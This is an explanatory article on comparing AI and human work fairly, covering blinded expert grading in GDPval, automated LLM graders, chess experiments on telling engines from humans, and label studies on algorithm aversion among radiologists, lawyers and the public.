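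Researchers could separate these explanations by having humans and models do the same tasks in two formats. If the AI's win rate fell when a formatted report became plain text with the same wording, presentation would be the cause. If it stayed the same, the gap would come from the tasks or the quality of the work. A preference for better presentation is a bias only in some tasks. Clear formatting makes a manual for concierges more useful, but it doesn't make a financial forecast more accurate.

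In the 2026 version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons into types of failure. Evaluators noted factual errors in only 2% to 3% of each model's samples and missing content in 4% to 8%. The researchers take this to mean that factual errors were relatively rare, but they may also have been harder to find. A missing chart is easy to see, while finding a wrong number in a spreadsheet may mean redoing the calculation. Evaluators spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, compared with the roughly 400 minutes an expert needed to do it.

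### Could the experts tell which work was AI?

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have been able to recognise the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. GPT-5's black squares would also have been a strong clue for anyone who had seen a few of its PDFs.

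Rewriting every answer in the same style, as some of the medical studies did, would be much harder here, because the layout of a slide deck, for example, is part of what the client asked for and what evaluators are supposed to judge. The researchers could still have asked evaluators to guess the source after each verdict, but they don't report doing so. Without those guesses, it is unclear how much the blinding failed, or whether recognizing the source helped or hurt the models.

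### Replacing the experts with language models

At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues use, an expert evaluator's first assessment of a task costs about $86, so 1,980 comparisons could cost up to about $170,000 for a single model. An automated grader costs far less and removes the need to recruit experts from 44 occupations.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a fully automated version, GDPval-AA, on the same 220 tasks. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, two AI models each complete a task, and a third compares their work without being told which model produced which. The grader is drawn from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A Bradley-Terry model then converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

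Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026 with a rating of 1866. The scale fixes one DeepSeek model's rating at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead over that model means the panel should prefer Claude's work about 82% of the time. The next two models, from Meta and Moonshot, were within ten points of Claude, well inside the margin of error.

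This rating doesn't show whether Claude did better than a professional, because the current version compares AI models only with one another. An earlier version, from June 2026, set human experts' work at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an unofficial reference page. That version included a human benchmark, but language models still did the grading.

The comparisons are source-blind, but the judges are automated graders rather than experts. Experts know from experience what happens when work like this goes wrong, and an automated grader is useful only to the extent that its choices match theirs. OpenAI measured 66% agreement between its own grader and experts on work by models from 2025. That figure doesn't apply to a different panel grading newer models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

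OpenAI's automated grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed the company's more capable models, which is consistent with models tending to favour work from their own family. The problem gets worse if developers also use a model to choose which answer to submit, as the researchers did when they had GPT-5 pick the best of its four attempts. A grader based on GPT-5 would then reward much the same qualities that GPT-5 had already selected for.

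Mixing graders from three companies reduces this kind of favouritism. Artificial Analysis also looked for it in a separate legal test with a similar panel and found very little. The GDPval-AA ranking is somewhat reassuring, since Meta and Moonshot have no model on the panel, while OpenAI has one and doesn't appear in the top 15.

But a mixed panel of models, like a panel of experts, can't correct for errors that all its members share. It would be better to have experts grade a fresh sample whenever a new generation of models is released, and to publish how often the AI graders agree with them on the closest comparisons.

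### Finished documents and real decisions

GDPval measures how well a model produces a document that someone has asked for. In the golf-club task, the client had already decided that a manual was needed, what it should cover and which steps the concierges should follow. In many jobs, making these decisions is the hardest part. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a human less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

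The evaluators judge the document before anyone has used it. Another task, for a touring band's sound technician, is to draw a stage plan showing every microphone and loudspeaker. An expert can check that the drummer has a monitor and that the inputs are numbered correctly. But some mistakes might be noticed only when a crew at the venue tries to set up from the plan.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses were. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that nearly 2% of all its attempts were catastrophic. The researchers don't give a matching figure for the human work.

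Whether a 2% risk is tolerable depends on what happens to the document next. If a supervisor reads the golf-club manual before it goes out, a bad draft wastes little more than time, but that time adds up. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produces a document 90 times as fast as an expert, but that an expert who checks its work and redoes the unsatisfactory tasks is only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Their estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the expert misses. For a prescription or a court ruling, that harm could outweigh all the time saved.

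## Chess, where move quality can be measured independently

In chess, researchers can check players' opinions of a move against an independent standard, because computer programs called engines play far better than any human and can score every move. This makes it much easier to find out whether the evaluators were right than in medicine, law and office work, where it is often hard.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, put the Elo rating of Stockfish 17, a free engine, at more than 3600. The highest-rated human in August 2025 had 2839. The Elo scale turns a difference in ratings into the weaker player's expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

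expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating difference ÷ 400))

A 761-point rating difference gives the best human an expected score of about 0.012 per game, or roughly one point from 80 games. This figure is approximate because engines and humans earn their ratings in separate competitions, but the engine is clearly much stronger.

An engine also scores a decision separately from its result. A player can make a bad move and still win because the opponent misses the reply, just as a patient can recover on the wrong antibiotic. Scoring moves also takes little effort. Sunde and colleagues used Stockfish to check more than 215,000 moves from professional games, whereas the MYCIN trial produced 800 ratings. They found that the longer a professional spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the engine's top-ranked move, probably because players think longest about the positions they find hardest.

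### How much a move costs

Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +100 means that a player's position is about as good as being one pawn ahead. Losing 100 centipawns matters a great deal in a balanced game and hardly at all in one that is already won, so it helps to convert evaluations into expected scores. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, use a formula from the chess website Lichess:

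expected score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × evaluation))

They call this the "win rate", but it is not the share of head-to-head comparisons that an AI wins. The loss from a move is the expected score after the engine's best move minus the expected score after the move played.

Suppose the best move would leave a player one pawn ahead, at +100, where the formula gives an expected score of 59.1%. The player overlooks a threat and ends up one pawn behind, at −100, which lowers the expected score by 18.2 percentage points to 40.9%. A player who slips from +800 to +600 also loses 200 centipawns, but their expected score falls by only 4.9 points, from 95.0% to 90.1%.

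These figures depend on which engine evaluates the position and whose games the formula comes from. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, fitted a similar curve to tournament games using an older version of Stockfish. On their curve, a one-pawn lead is worth about 67%. A loss of 18 points is therefore most useful for comparison with other losses from the same formula, not as a literal change in someone's chances.

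Even so, average loss per move tracks skill well. Among the 24 players in the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, its correlation with player rating was −0.81, meaning that higher-rated players tended to lose less per move.

The measure is less independent when an engine scores its own moves. Eisma and colleagues used Stockfish 16.1 to score games that included moves by Stockfish 16, which were bound to score well. Using several engines reduces this problem. Regan and colleagues analysed more than 700,000 positions from human games with four different engines and found similar patterns of error with each.

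Engines also evaluate moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. If a player sets a trap that a tired opponent will probably fall into, the engine may score it as a mistake. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that human players can take advantage of an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. A grandmaster who prefers the trap to the engine's move may therefore be giving good practical advice.

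### A hidden computer and a suspected human

Most research on hidden sources in chess has tested whether players can recognise a computer, rather than whether they can recognise good moves. An early test was at the Hamburg Chess Festival in August 1980, when grandmaster Helmut Pfleger was playing many opponents at once. ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (2)* is a first-hand account by one of the organisers, who was making a television documentary about computer chess.

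One of Pfleger's opponents, Dieter Steinwender, had a radio receiver hidden under his hair. The organiser watched from high above the hall and used the radio to tell him Belle's moves. Belle was a chess machine that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had just finished building. ChessBase's *the pioneers of cheating in chess* includes the original footage and describes this as the first known case of a computer secretly helping a human during a game.

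Pfleger won the game against the computer, according to a retelling by Gizmodo. The organisers called the experiment a Turing test of sorts, but it was fairly easy to pass because a grandmaster giving a simultaneous exhibition has little time for each board. In 1980, a grandmaster also had no particular reason to suspect that an amateur was receiving moves by radio. A single game also can't show how often a grandmaster would be fooled.

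Garry Kasparov had the opposite suspicion in 1997. He knew he was playing IBM's Deep Blue, but after losing the second game of their match he suggested that a person had intervened. Deep Blue had made a quiet positional move instead of taking a chance to win material, which didn't fit Kasparov's idea of how computers played. IBM denied that anyone had helped the machine during the game.

Kasparov's suspicion depended on what he expected from a computer. Those expectations go out of date, sometimes because human play changes. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, which proposes breaking tournament ties by comparing players' errors as scored by an engine, argues that top players now play more like engines than they used to, partly because they learn from them. A move that would have looked mechanical in 1997 might now come from a well-prepared human.

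### Twenty-four players and four kinds of opponent

Eisma and colleagues ran a much more controlled test. They recruited 24 chess players with an average rating of 1564 on Lichess's scale for fast games, which is far below master level. Each played eight games, two against each of four opponents:

- a human player
- Maia, an engine trained to predict what humans would play
- Stockfish 16, weakened to level 4 out of 20
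- Stockfish 16 at full strength

The experiment used a version of Maia trained on 12 million games by people rated around 1100. Maia predicts a move directly from the position, without searching through possible continuations as Stockfish does, and its predictions can include the sort of mistake a human might make.

Every game started at move 10, from a balanced position that allowed several reasonable moves. The researchers chose a new position for each game so that the human opponent could not learn from earlier games. They used all 24 possible orders of the four opponents, one for each participant. Participants knew that their job was to identify the opponent, not necessarily to win, and that the mix of humans and engines might vary.

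An experimenter entered each of the opponent's moves after about 10 seconds. Engines often reply at once, even in complicated positions, so without this delay their speed could have identified them. The delay also removed a sign of human play, since people normally think longer about some moves than others. Each side had only five minutes, so the opponent had time for about 30 moves. A participant in a hopeless position could therefore still win on time, which is one reason to look at the engine's evaluation as well as the result.

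After each game, participants said whether they had played a human or an engine. There were 48 games against each opponent.

| Opponent | Approximate rating | Called human | Called engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1136 | 34 (71%) | 14 (29%) |
| Maia | 1100 | 33 (69%) | 15 (31%) |
| Weakened Stockfish | slightly above the participants | 18 (38%) | 30 (63%) |
| Full-strength Stockfish | over 3600 | 12 (25%) | 36 (75%) |

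Participants judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they did the human player. They recognised full-strength Stockfish in three-quarters of its games, which gives a blinding index of 0.5, a clear failure of blinding.

The near-tie between Maia and the human is imprecise, because the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 18 percentage points even if all the games were independent. Maia often passed for human in this experiment, but a larger one might find that players can tell Maia from a person somewhat better than chance.

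Participants were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60%. They would have done better by answering "engine" every time, since three-quarters of their opponents were engines. Instead they answered "human" in 97 games and "engine" in 95. Nobody had told them the true proportion, and they seem to have answered as if it were about half.

### Why the same blunder looked human and mechanical

Participants often gave the same kind of evidence for opposite conclusions. Some who thought weakened Stockfish was human pointed out that it had missed a checkmate, which they believed a computer would never do. Others cited missed checkmates as a reason for calling it an engine.

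A blunder can reasonably suggest either a human or a computer opponent, depending on what the player expects from a computer. A player who thinks engines are nearly perfect will take it as proof of a human opponent, while one who knows that programmers weaken engines by making them play bad moves on purpose will see it as a programmed mistake. When participants took the human opponent for an engine, their reasons included simple mistakes and aimless waiting moves, which they attributed to a low-level program.

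Weakened Stockfish calculates well most of the time but occasionally plays a lower-ranked move, so a player may face several precise moves followed by one with no obvious purpose. Participants used words such as "strange", "odd" and "random" more often during these games than during the others. This suggests that many of Stockfish's mistakes were unlike those they were used to seeing from people.

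The evidence about players' reasons is more limited than the counts. Participants explained only some of their answers, and Eisma and colleagues had GPT-4o condense the explanations into one sentence for each combination of opponent and guess. They chose a model to avoid introducing their own bias, but a one-sentence summary can't show how many people gave each reason. Showing several players the same blunder and asking each who had made it would have been more informative.

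### Strength or style?

The four opponents differed in strength as well as style, so the experiment can't show which of the two the players noticed. The human and Maia were weaker than the average participant, while the two versions of Stockfish were stronger. A player who ignored style and called every strong opponent an engine would have produced much the same pattern. Maia might have passed as human partly because it was easy to beat.

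Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with an extreme case. A world's best player who lost badly to an unknown opponent could conclude from the result alone that the opponent was an engine, because no human plays that well. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with players and opponents of similar ratings.

Alan Turing described an imitation game based on chess in 1948, two years before his better-known version, and specified that the human should be "a rather poor" player. This would have kept the human from standing out by playing well, since chess programs of the time would have been weak. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) offers another interpretation. Weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves and less on recognising familiar positions than stronger players do, so a poor player may think more like a machine that searches.

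There is separate evidence that an engine can win about as many games as a weak human without choosing the same moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, tested versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting how far ahead they searched. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The version that searched 15 moves deep, for example, matched the moves of players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100.

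Stronger players in the experiment tended to identify full-strength Stockfish correctly more often (a correlation of −0.37 between rating and answering "human") and to mistake Maia for a human more often (0.38). Eisma and colleagues suggest that better players were good at recognising human-like moves but didn't realise that an engine could produce them. However, neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.40 in either direction with 24 participants, so these results are only a reason to test the idea on more players.

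### The closest thing to a blind rating

The same questionnaire asked participants to rate their opponent's strength from 1 to 7, which is close to source-blind judging. Participants rated full-strength Stockfish highest, weakened Stockfish next, and Maia and the human lower. That order matches the opponents' real strength, so the blind ratings were at least roughly right.

Stronger players also judged the weak opponents to be weaker. The correlation between a participant's rating and the strength they attributed to the opponent was −0.43 for the human and −0.54 for Maia, both statistically significant. Better players may have noticed more of the mistakes, or they may just have won more easily and judged the opponent accordingly.

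These ratings are a poor substitute for expert judging of moves. Participants rated an entire game they had just played, so the result could easily have influenced them. They also guessed the source before rating, as the internists who rated CaBot's texts did, and the guess could have influenced the rating. Researchers could avoid both problems by showing evaluators single positions from other people's games and asking for the rating before the guess.

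No study appears to have had strong players rate individual moves without knowing whether a human or an engine chose them. Newer research on human-like engines still mostly tests whether they pass for human. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a chess engine's internal calculations and reported that the combined system's play passed as human in most trials. People also compared its commentary on games with that of a version that received the engine's output only as text, and preferred the first system's strategic insight and depth of explanation. That comparison measured quality, but both commentaries came from machines, and people rated explanations instead of moves.

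In other research, players gave opinions knowing they were facing a computer. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) collected comments on Allie, another engine designed to play like a human. One player, with a rating of 2004, said the least human part of Allie's play was that it would trade pieces when already behind. But the player admitted that knowing Allie was a bot had affected this opinion, and that they would probably have suspected nothing in a normal game.

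### What grandmasters miss

If strong players rated moves blind, they would probably undervalue some of the best ones. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Schut and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. All four were current or former world champions.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that seemed absent from human games. They kept the ones that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters first tried to find the right move in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and planned continuations for them, and attempted a new set based on the same patterns.

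| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one of the first positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual principles. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour took an extra move, but it drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice with the pawn on its new square, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

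A grandmaster who saw the two bishop moves without knowing their source might well have rated the ordinary one higher. Hiding the source would not have prevented this, because the mistake would come from ideas about good chess that most grandmasters share, not from prejudice against computers.

The solving rates exaggerate how often grandmasters overlook good moves. Schut and colleagues picked positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so most were unusually difficult. They also counted only AlphaZero's choice as correct, so a grandmaster's move could be almost as good and still score zero. Reporting how much expected score each answer lost, as calculated by a different engine, would have separated near misses from real mistakes.

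The improvement is also uncertain, because there were only four grandmasters and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of positions may have been easier, or the first set may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Results improved for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

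The grandmasters' comments suggest that experts can appreciate a move they would not have found. After studying the solutions, they called some of the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described an idea as hard to spot. But they presumably knew that the solutions came from AlphaZero, and its reputation may have made them more generous. They also saw the intended follow-up moves, which make the purpose of a bishop's detour much easier to understand.

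An experiment could separate these influences using existing material. Eisma and colleagues suggest searching online databases for positions in which humans, Maia and Stockfish chose different moves, and asking players to reflect on them. Strong players could rate those moves without knowing their sources, and an engine that had not supplied any of the moves could calculate how much each one lost compared with the best move. Half of the players could also see the next few moves of each plan, to test whether this helped them recognise good moves that looked unnatural. A separate group could rate the moves with the sources revealed, to measure how much the labels changed the ratings.

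## Algorithm aversion: experiments that change only the label

A label experiment shows people the same content under different stated sources. For example, researchers might give everyone the same medical advice, but tell a randomly chosen half that a doctor wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If the two groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause. Researchers hide the source from judges to avoid this bias.

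An ordinary unblinded comparison can't measure this bias because the answers differ as well as the labels. The MYCIN team could therefore only suspect that its early evaluators had held a computer to a stricter standard. Asking blinded evaluators to guess the source doesn't measure the bias either. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written it. They guessed the source about as well as chance, but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Believing in a human author may have made them more generous, or they may have liked an answer and concluded that an expert had written it. Assigning the labels at random rules out the second explanation.

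The bias could affect much of the research. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people rated language models' output. Only 41 reported that their evaluators were blinded, 20 were unblinded, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

### Aversion and appreciation

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) as finding algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes this as people sometimes being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, even if they know almost nothing about how the algorithm works.

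Both findings can be true because Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people react to an algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues studied how closely people follow advice under each label. Someone could at first trust an algorithm more than a human adviser and still give up on it sooner after an error.

Neither result shows how a label changes an expert's rating of a finished answer, which is what matters for source-blind judging. Results from the general public may not carry over to experts, since *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that aversion is often stronger among people who know the subject well.

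### Radiologists and X-ray advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a label experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and it was wrong in two of the eight cases.

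The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both sources as having a record "on par with experts in the field". Each physician saw only one label, because those who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their views about AI.

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label (p = 0.001). They rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice, so the label mattered about half as much as correctness. The AI label lowered the other physicians' ratings by 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant.

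Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other does not show that the groups differ. The two effects differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, which we calculated from the published standard errors. If both groups were equally averse, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but only weak evidence that their expertise was the reason.

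The label had no significant effect on the final diagnosis in either group. Physicians followed bad advice from both sources. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Radiologists said they thought less of the AI's advice than of Dr Johnson's, but they seem to have relied on both about equally.

The rating form may explain part of this mismatch. Its quality rating combined four questions. Physicians rated how much they agreed with the findings and how useful the findings were, but also how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. A radiologist could agree with every finding and still prefer to consult a colleague next time. Evaluators in a source-blind study couldn't answer questions about an unnamed source, so the half-point effect is not a direct estimate of how much blinding would change a panel's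 scores.

### A second X-ray study with a different result

The aversion disappeared when the same group repeated the experiment about two years later. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same cases and labels with 223 physicians, but all the advice was correct. Half of each physician's cases also had arrows on the X-ray pointing to the problem.

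Radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher under the AI label, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. Neither difference was close to significant. (The paper's abstract says that physicians rated AI advice higher, but its results don't support this.)

The label did seem to affect diagnoses. When the advice came without arrows, physicians had about twice the odds of a correct diagnosis if the advice carried the AI label. With arrows, the figures imply odds only about 1.2 times as high. All the advice was correct, so physicians who agreed with it got the diagnosis right, and the higher odds may mean that they trusted the AI more. Radiologists also felt more confident in their diagnoses when the advice supposedly came from the AI. The label changed ratings but not diagnoses in the first study, and the reverse happened in the second, so an expert's rating of a source is a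 poor guide to whether they will follow it.

The missing errors may be one reason the ratings differed. Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings that physicians in both studies gave to correct advice without arrows. The average for human-labelled advice hardly changed between the first study (5.28) and the second (5.26), but the average for AI-labelled advice rose from 4.96 to 5.28. This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, since only the first group had seen the supposed AI make mistakes.

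But the two studies had different participants, and opinions of AI may have changed between them. The researchers found no difference in general attitudes or self-reported knowledge that would explain the result, although they asked only a few questions. The first study could provide a better test because its cases appeared in random order. If errors caused the aversion, physicians should have rated the AI's correct advice lower after seeing a wrong diagnosis than before.

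The answers of real AI systems nearly always include some errors. If experts judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's, an unblinded panel could underrate an AI that makes as many mistakes as the people it is compared with.

### Five physicians, with and without blinding

A more recent study found almost no difference between blinded and unblinded ratings of real AI answers. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, worked with five physicians at a hospital in southern Israel. In the first stage, the physicians put difficult questions about their own patients to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool based on a language model, and rated each answer. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source. The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

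It would be easy to read this as proof that the label makes no difference, but several other things changed between the stages:

| | Unblinded stage | Blinded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | 25 | 25 different ones |
| Who questioned the AI | The physician, with up to ten questions per model | A trained researcher |
| Editing | None | Same layout, length and style for every answer |
| Answers to each question | Three from AI | Three from AI, one from a human |

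These changes could have hidden a label effect. Asking follow-up questions probably gets a physician a more useful answer, which should raise the unblinded ratings. If knowing the source lowered those ratings by a similar amount, the two effects would cancel out. Of the citations checked for relevance, 99% were relevant to the case in the unblinded stage and 86% in the blinded stage, which is some evidence that the answers differed in quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether physicians preferred answers they had obtained themselves, and the study suits that question better.

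A p-value of 0.90 means that if the label made no real difference, a gap in ratings at least as large as the observed one would turn up 90% of the time. Even in an experiment that changes only the label, such a p-value would not show that the ratings were equal.

By the paper's own calculations, if ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.52 points on its five-point scale. The radiologists' 0.53 points came from a seven-point scale, which has six steps instead of four, so the equivalent here is about 0.35 points, and the study could have missed a bias that large. If the standard deviation was only half a point, the study had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 points. But the calculations don't account for all the ratings coming from only five physicians, and five others might have had quite different views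 about AI.

Showing that blinding makes no practical difference would take many more evaluators and, as in a non-inferiority test, a margin fixed in advance.

### Lawyers reading the same document

The label had a large effect among lawyers. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students to rate two one-page documents, one brief and one more detailed, in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. People had written both, but half of the participants saw the brief one labelled as AI-generated and the detailed one as human-crafted, and the rest saw the labels swapped.

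The documents averaged 4.69 for correctness on a five-point scale under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label. The averages for language quality were 4.55 and 3.97. One participant wrote that the last paragraph of a document appeared "artificial", but admitted that it contained the same information as the human-written one.

Because of the label alone, an unblinded study could report a large lead for humans over AI even if the two were equally good. On correctness, 35 participants scored the human-labelled document higher, 7 scored the AI-labelled one higher, and 33 scored them equally. If ties count as half a win, the human-labelled document won 69% of the time on correctness and 75% on language quality. Participants generally preferred the detailed document, but each label appeared on each document about equally often, so that preference doesn't explain the gap.

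Most panels would probably show a smaller effect, because every participant in this experiment saw both labels side by side, in large coloured type, and had to score "the AI-generated document" and "the human-crafted document" in turn. This encourages people to look for a difference. Gaube and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each physician only one label.

The label seemed to affect students more than practising lawyers. It changed students' correctness scores by 0.62 points and lawyers' by 0.31. The first X-ray study found the opposite pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either study. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that experts are more averse than novices.

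Nobody criticised either document for failing to meet the legal requirements, whichever label it carried. The participants complained about matters such as wording, structure and missing details. They could check the legal requirements against a section of the Czech Civil Code, whereas good legal style is largely a matter of taste.

No label experiment with chess players seems to exist.

### Medical advice and the public

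Patients and other members of the public also rate medical advice lower when they think an AI wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 1,050 people from about 60 countries and the other with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Everyone read the same four exchanges about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The answers were labeled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. The third label was true, since ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them.

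In the first experiment, participants rated the advice as more reliable under the physician label than under the AI label (d = 0.28, where *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). This effect is fairly small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. The effect on empathy ratings was similar. Both effects appeared again in the second experiment, where participants were also less willing to follow the advice if it was labeled as involving an AI.

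In the first experiment, saying that a physician had worked with the AI made no difference to reliability or empathy ratings. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated a physician as less competent if they read that the physician used AI, even for administrative work.

The label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. Readers can judge clarity for themselves, but most can't check whether medical advice is reliable. The label also did not change how many people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The share was 19.3% for the physician label, 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the label naming both. This suggests that people were willing to try the AI, but saving a link takes little effort, so it doesn't show that they would act on the AI's advice.

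### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans?

The X-ray, legal and public experiments compared an AI label with a human one, so they can't show whether people mark machines down or humans up. Adding a third, unlabelled version can separate these effects and brings the experiment closer to a source-blind study, in which every answer is unlabelled.

The few experiments that include an unlabeled condition suggest that much of the effect comes from people giving higher ratings to work labeled as human. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated AI-written advice higher when it carried an expert label than when it had no label (d = 0.47 for overall quality). *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people judge comments, some of which contained logical fallacies. Among those who remembered their label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments labeled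 human, 2.88 for those labeled AI, and 2.71 for those with no label, so the AI label did not lower trust compared with no label.

Trust in an unlabelled comment is hard to interpret, because readers may be wary of any anonymous author or guess the source themselves. Still, removing the labels would change the gap between the AI's ratings and the human comparators' ratings. If most of the effect is a bonus for humans, the comparators' ratings would fall more than the AI's would rise.

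### When the label matters

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers the main explanation for these mixed results. It found that people prefer AI (d = 0.27) when they think both that the AI is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Otherwise they prefer humans (d = −0.50). For example, MIT Sloan says people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales.

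By this account, labels should hurt an AI more when it writes a treatment plan for a particular patient than when it makes a calculation. A group of coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study and how much the task needed to be tailored to the individual, but the researchers did not ask all the participants what they thought of AI. The result is therefore a pattern across studies, and these two conditions may be only part of the cause.

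The other large meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a smaller average aversion (d = −0.21) across 440 effects from 76,142 participants. They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and is often a product of how researchers study it. Both meta-analyses include many studies of consumers choosing between a human and an AI service, so their averages are weak evidence of how specialists would rate a prescription.

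*AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation of AI was stronger when each participant saw only one source. That supports the suspicion that side-by-side labels, like those the Czech lawyers saw, make AI look worse.

The label may also matter less when people have strong views about the content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people read policy messages attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The labels changed who people thought had written the messages, but did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

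### The source as evidence

The source of an answer is often relevant, so it may be wrong to call all of this bias. A patient who can't check a diagnosis has good reason to trust an experienced doctor over a stranger. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which involved more than 1,100 online workers, found that people's prior beliefs about whether a source suited the task were a key factor in how receptive they were to its advice. Relying on such beliefs is broadly reasonable if they are accurate.

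Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 70%. When you check their answers, 90% of the right ones look right to you, and so do 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from the better adviser, 81 right ones and 4 wrong ones will look right, so an answer that passes your check has a 95% chance of being correct. For the weaker adviser, the numbers are 63 and 12, and the chance is 84%. The better adviser's answer therefore deserves more trust, even if the two answers are identical. If you could spot every wrong answer, the adviser's record would no longer matter.

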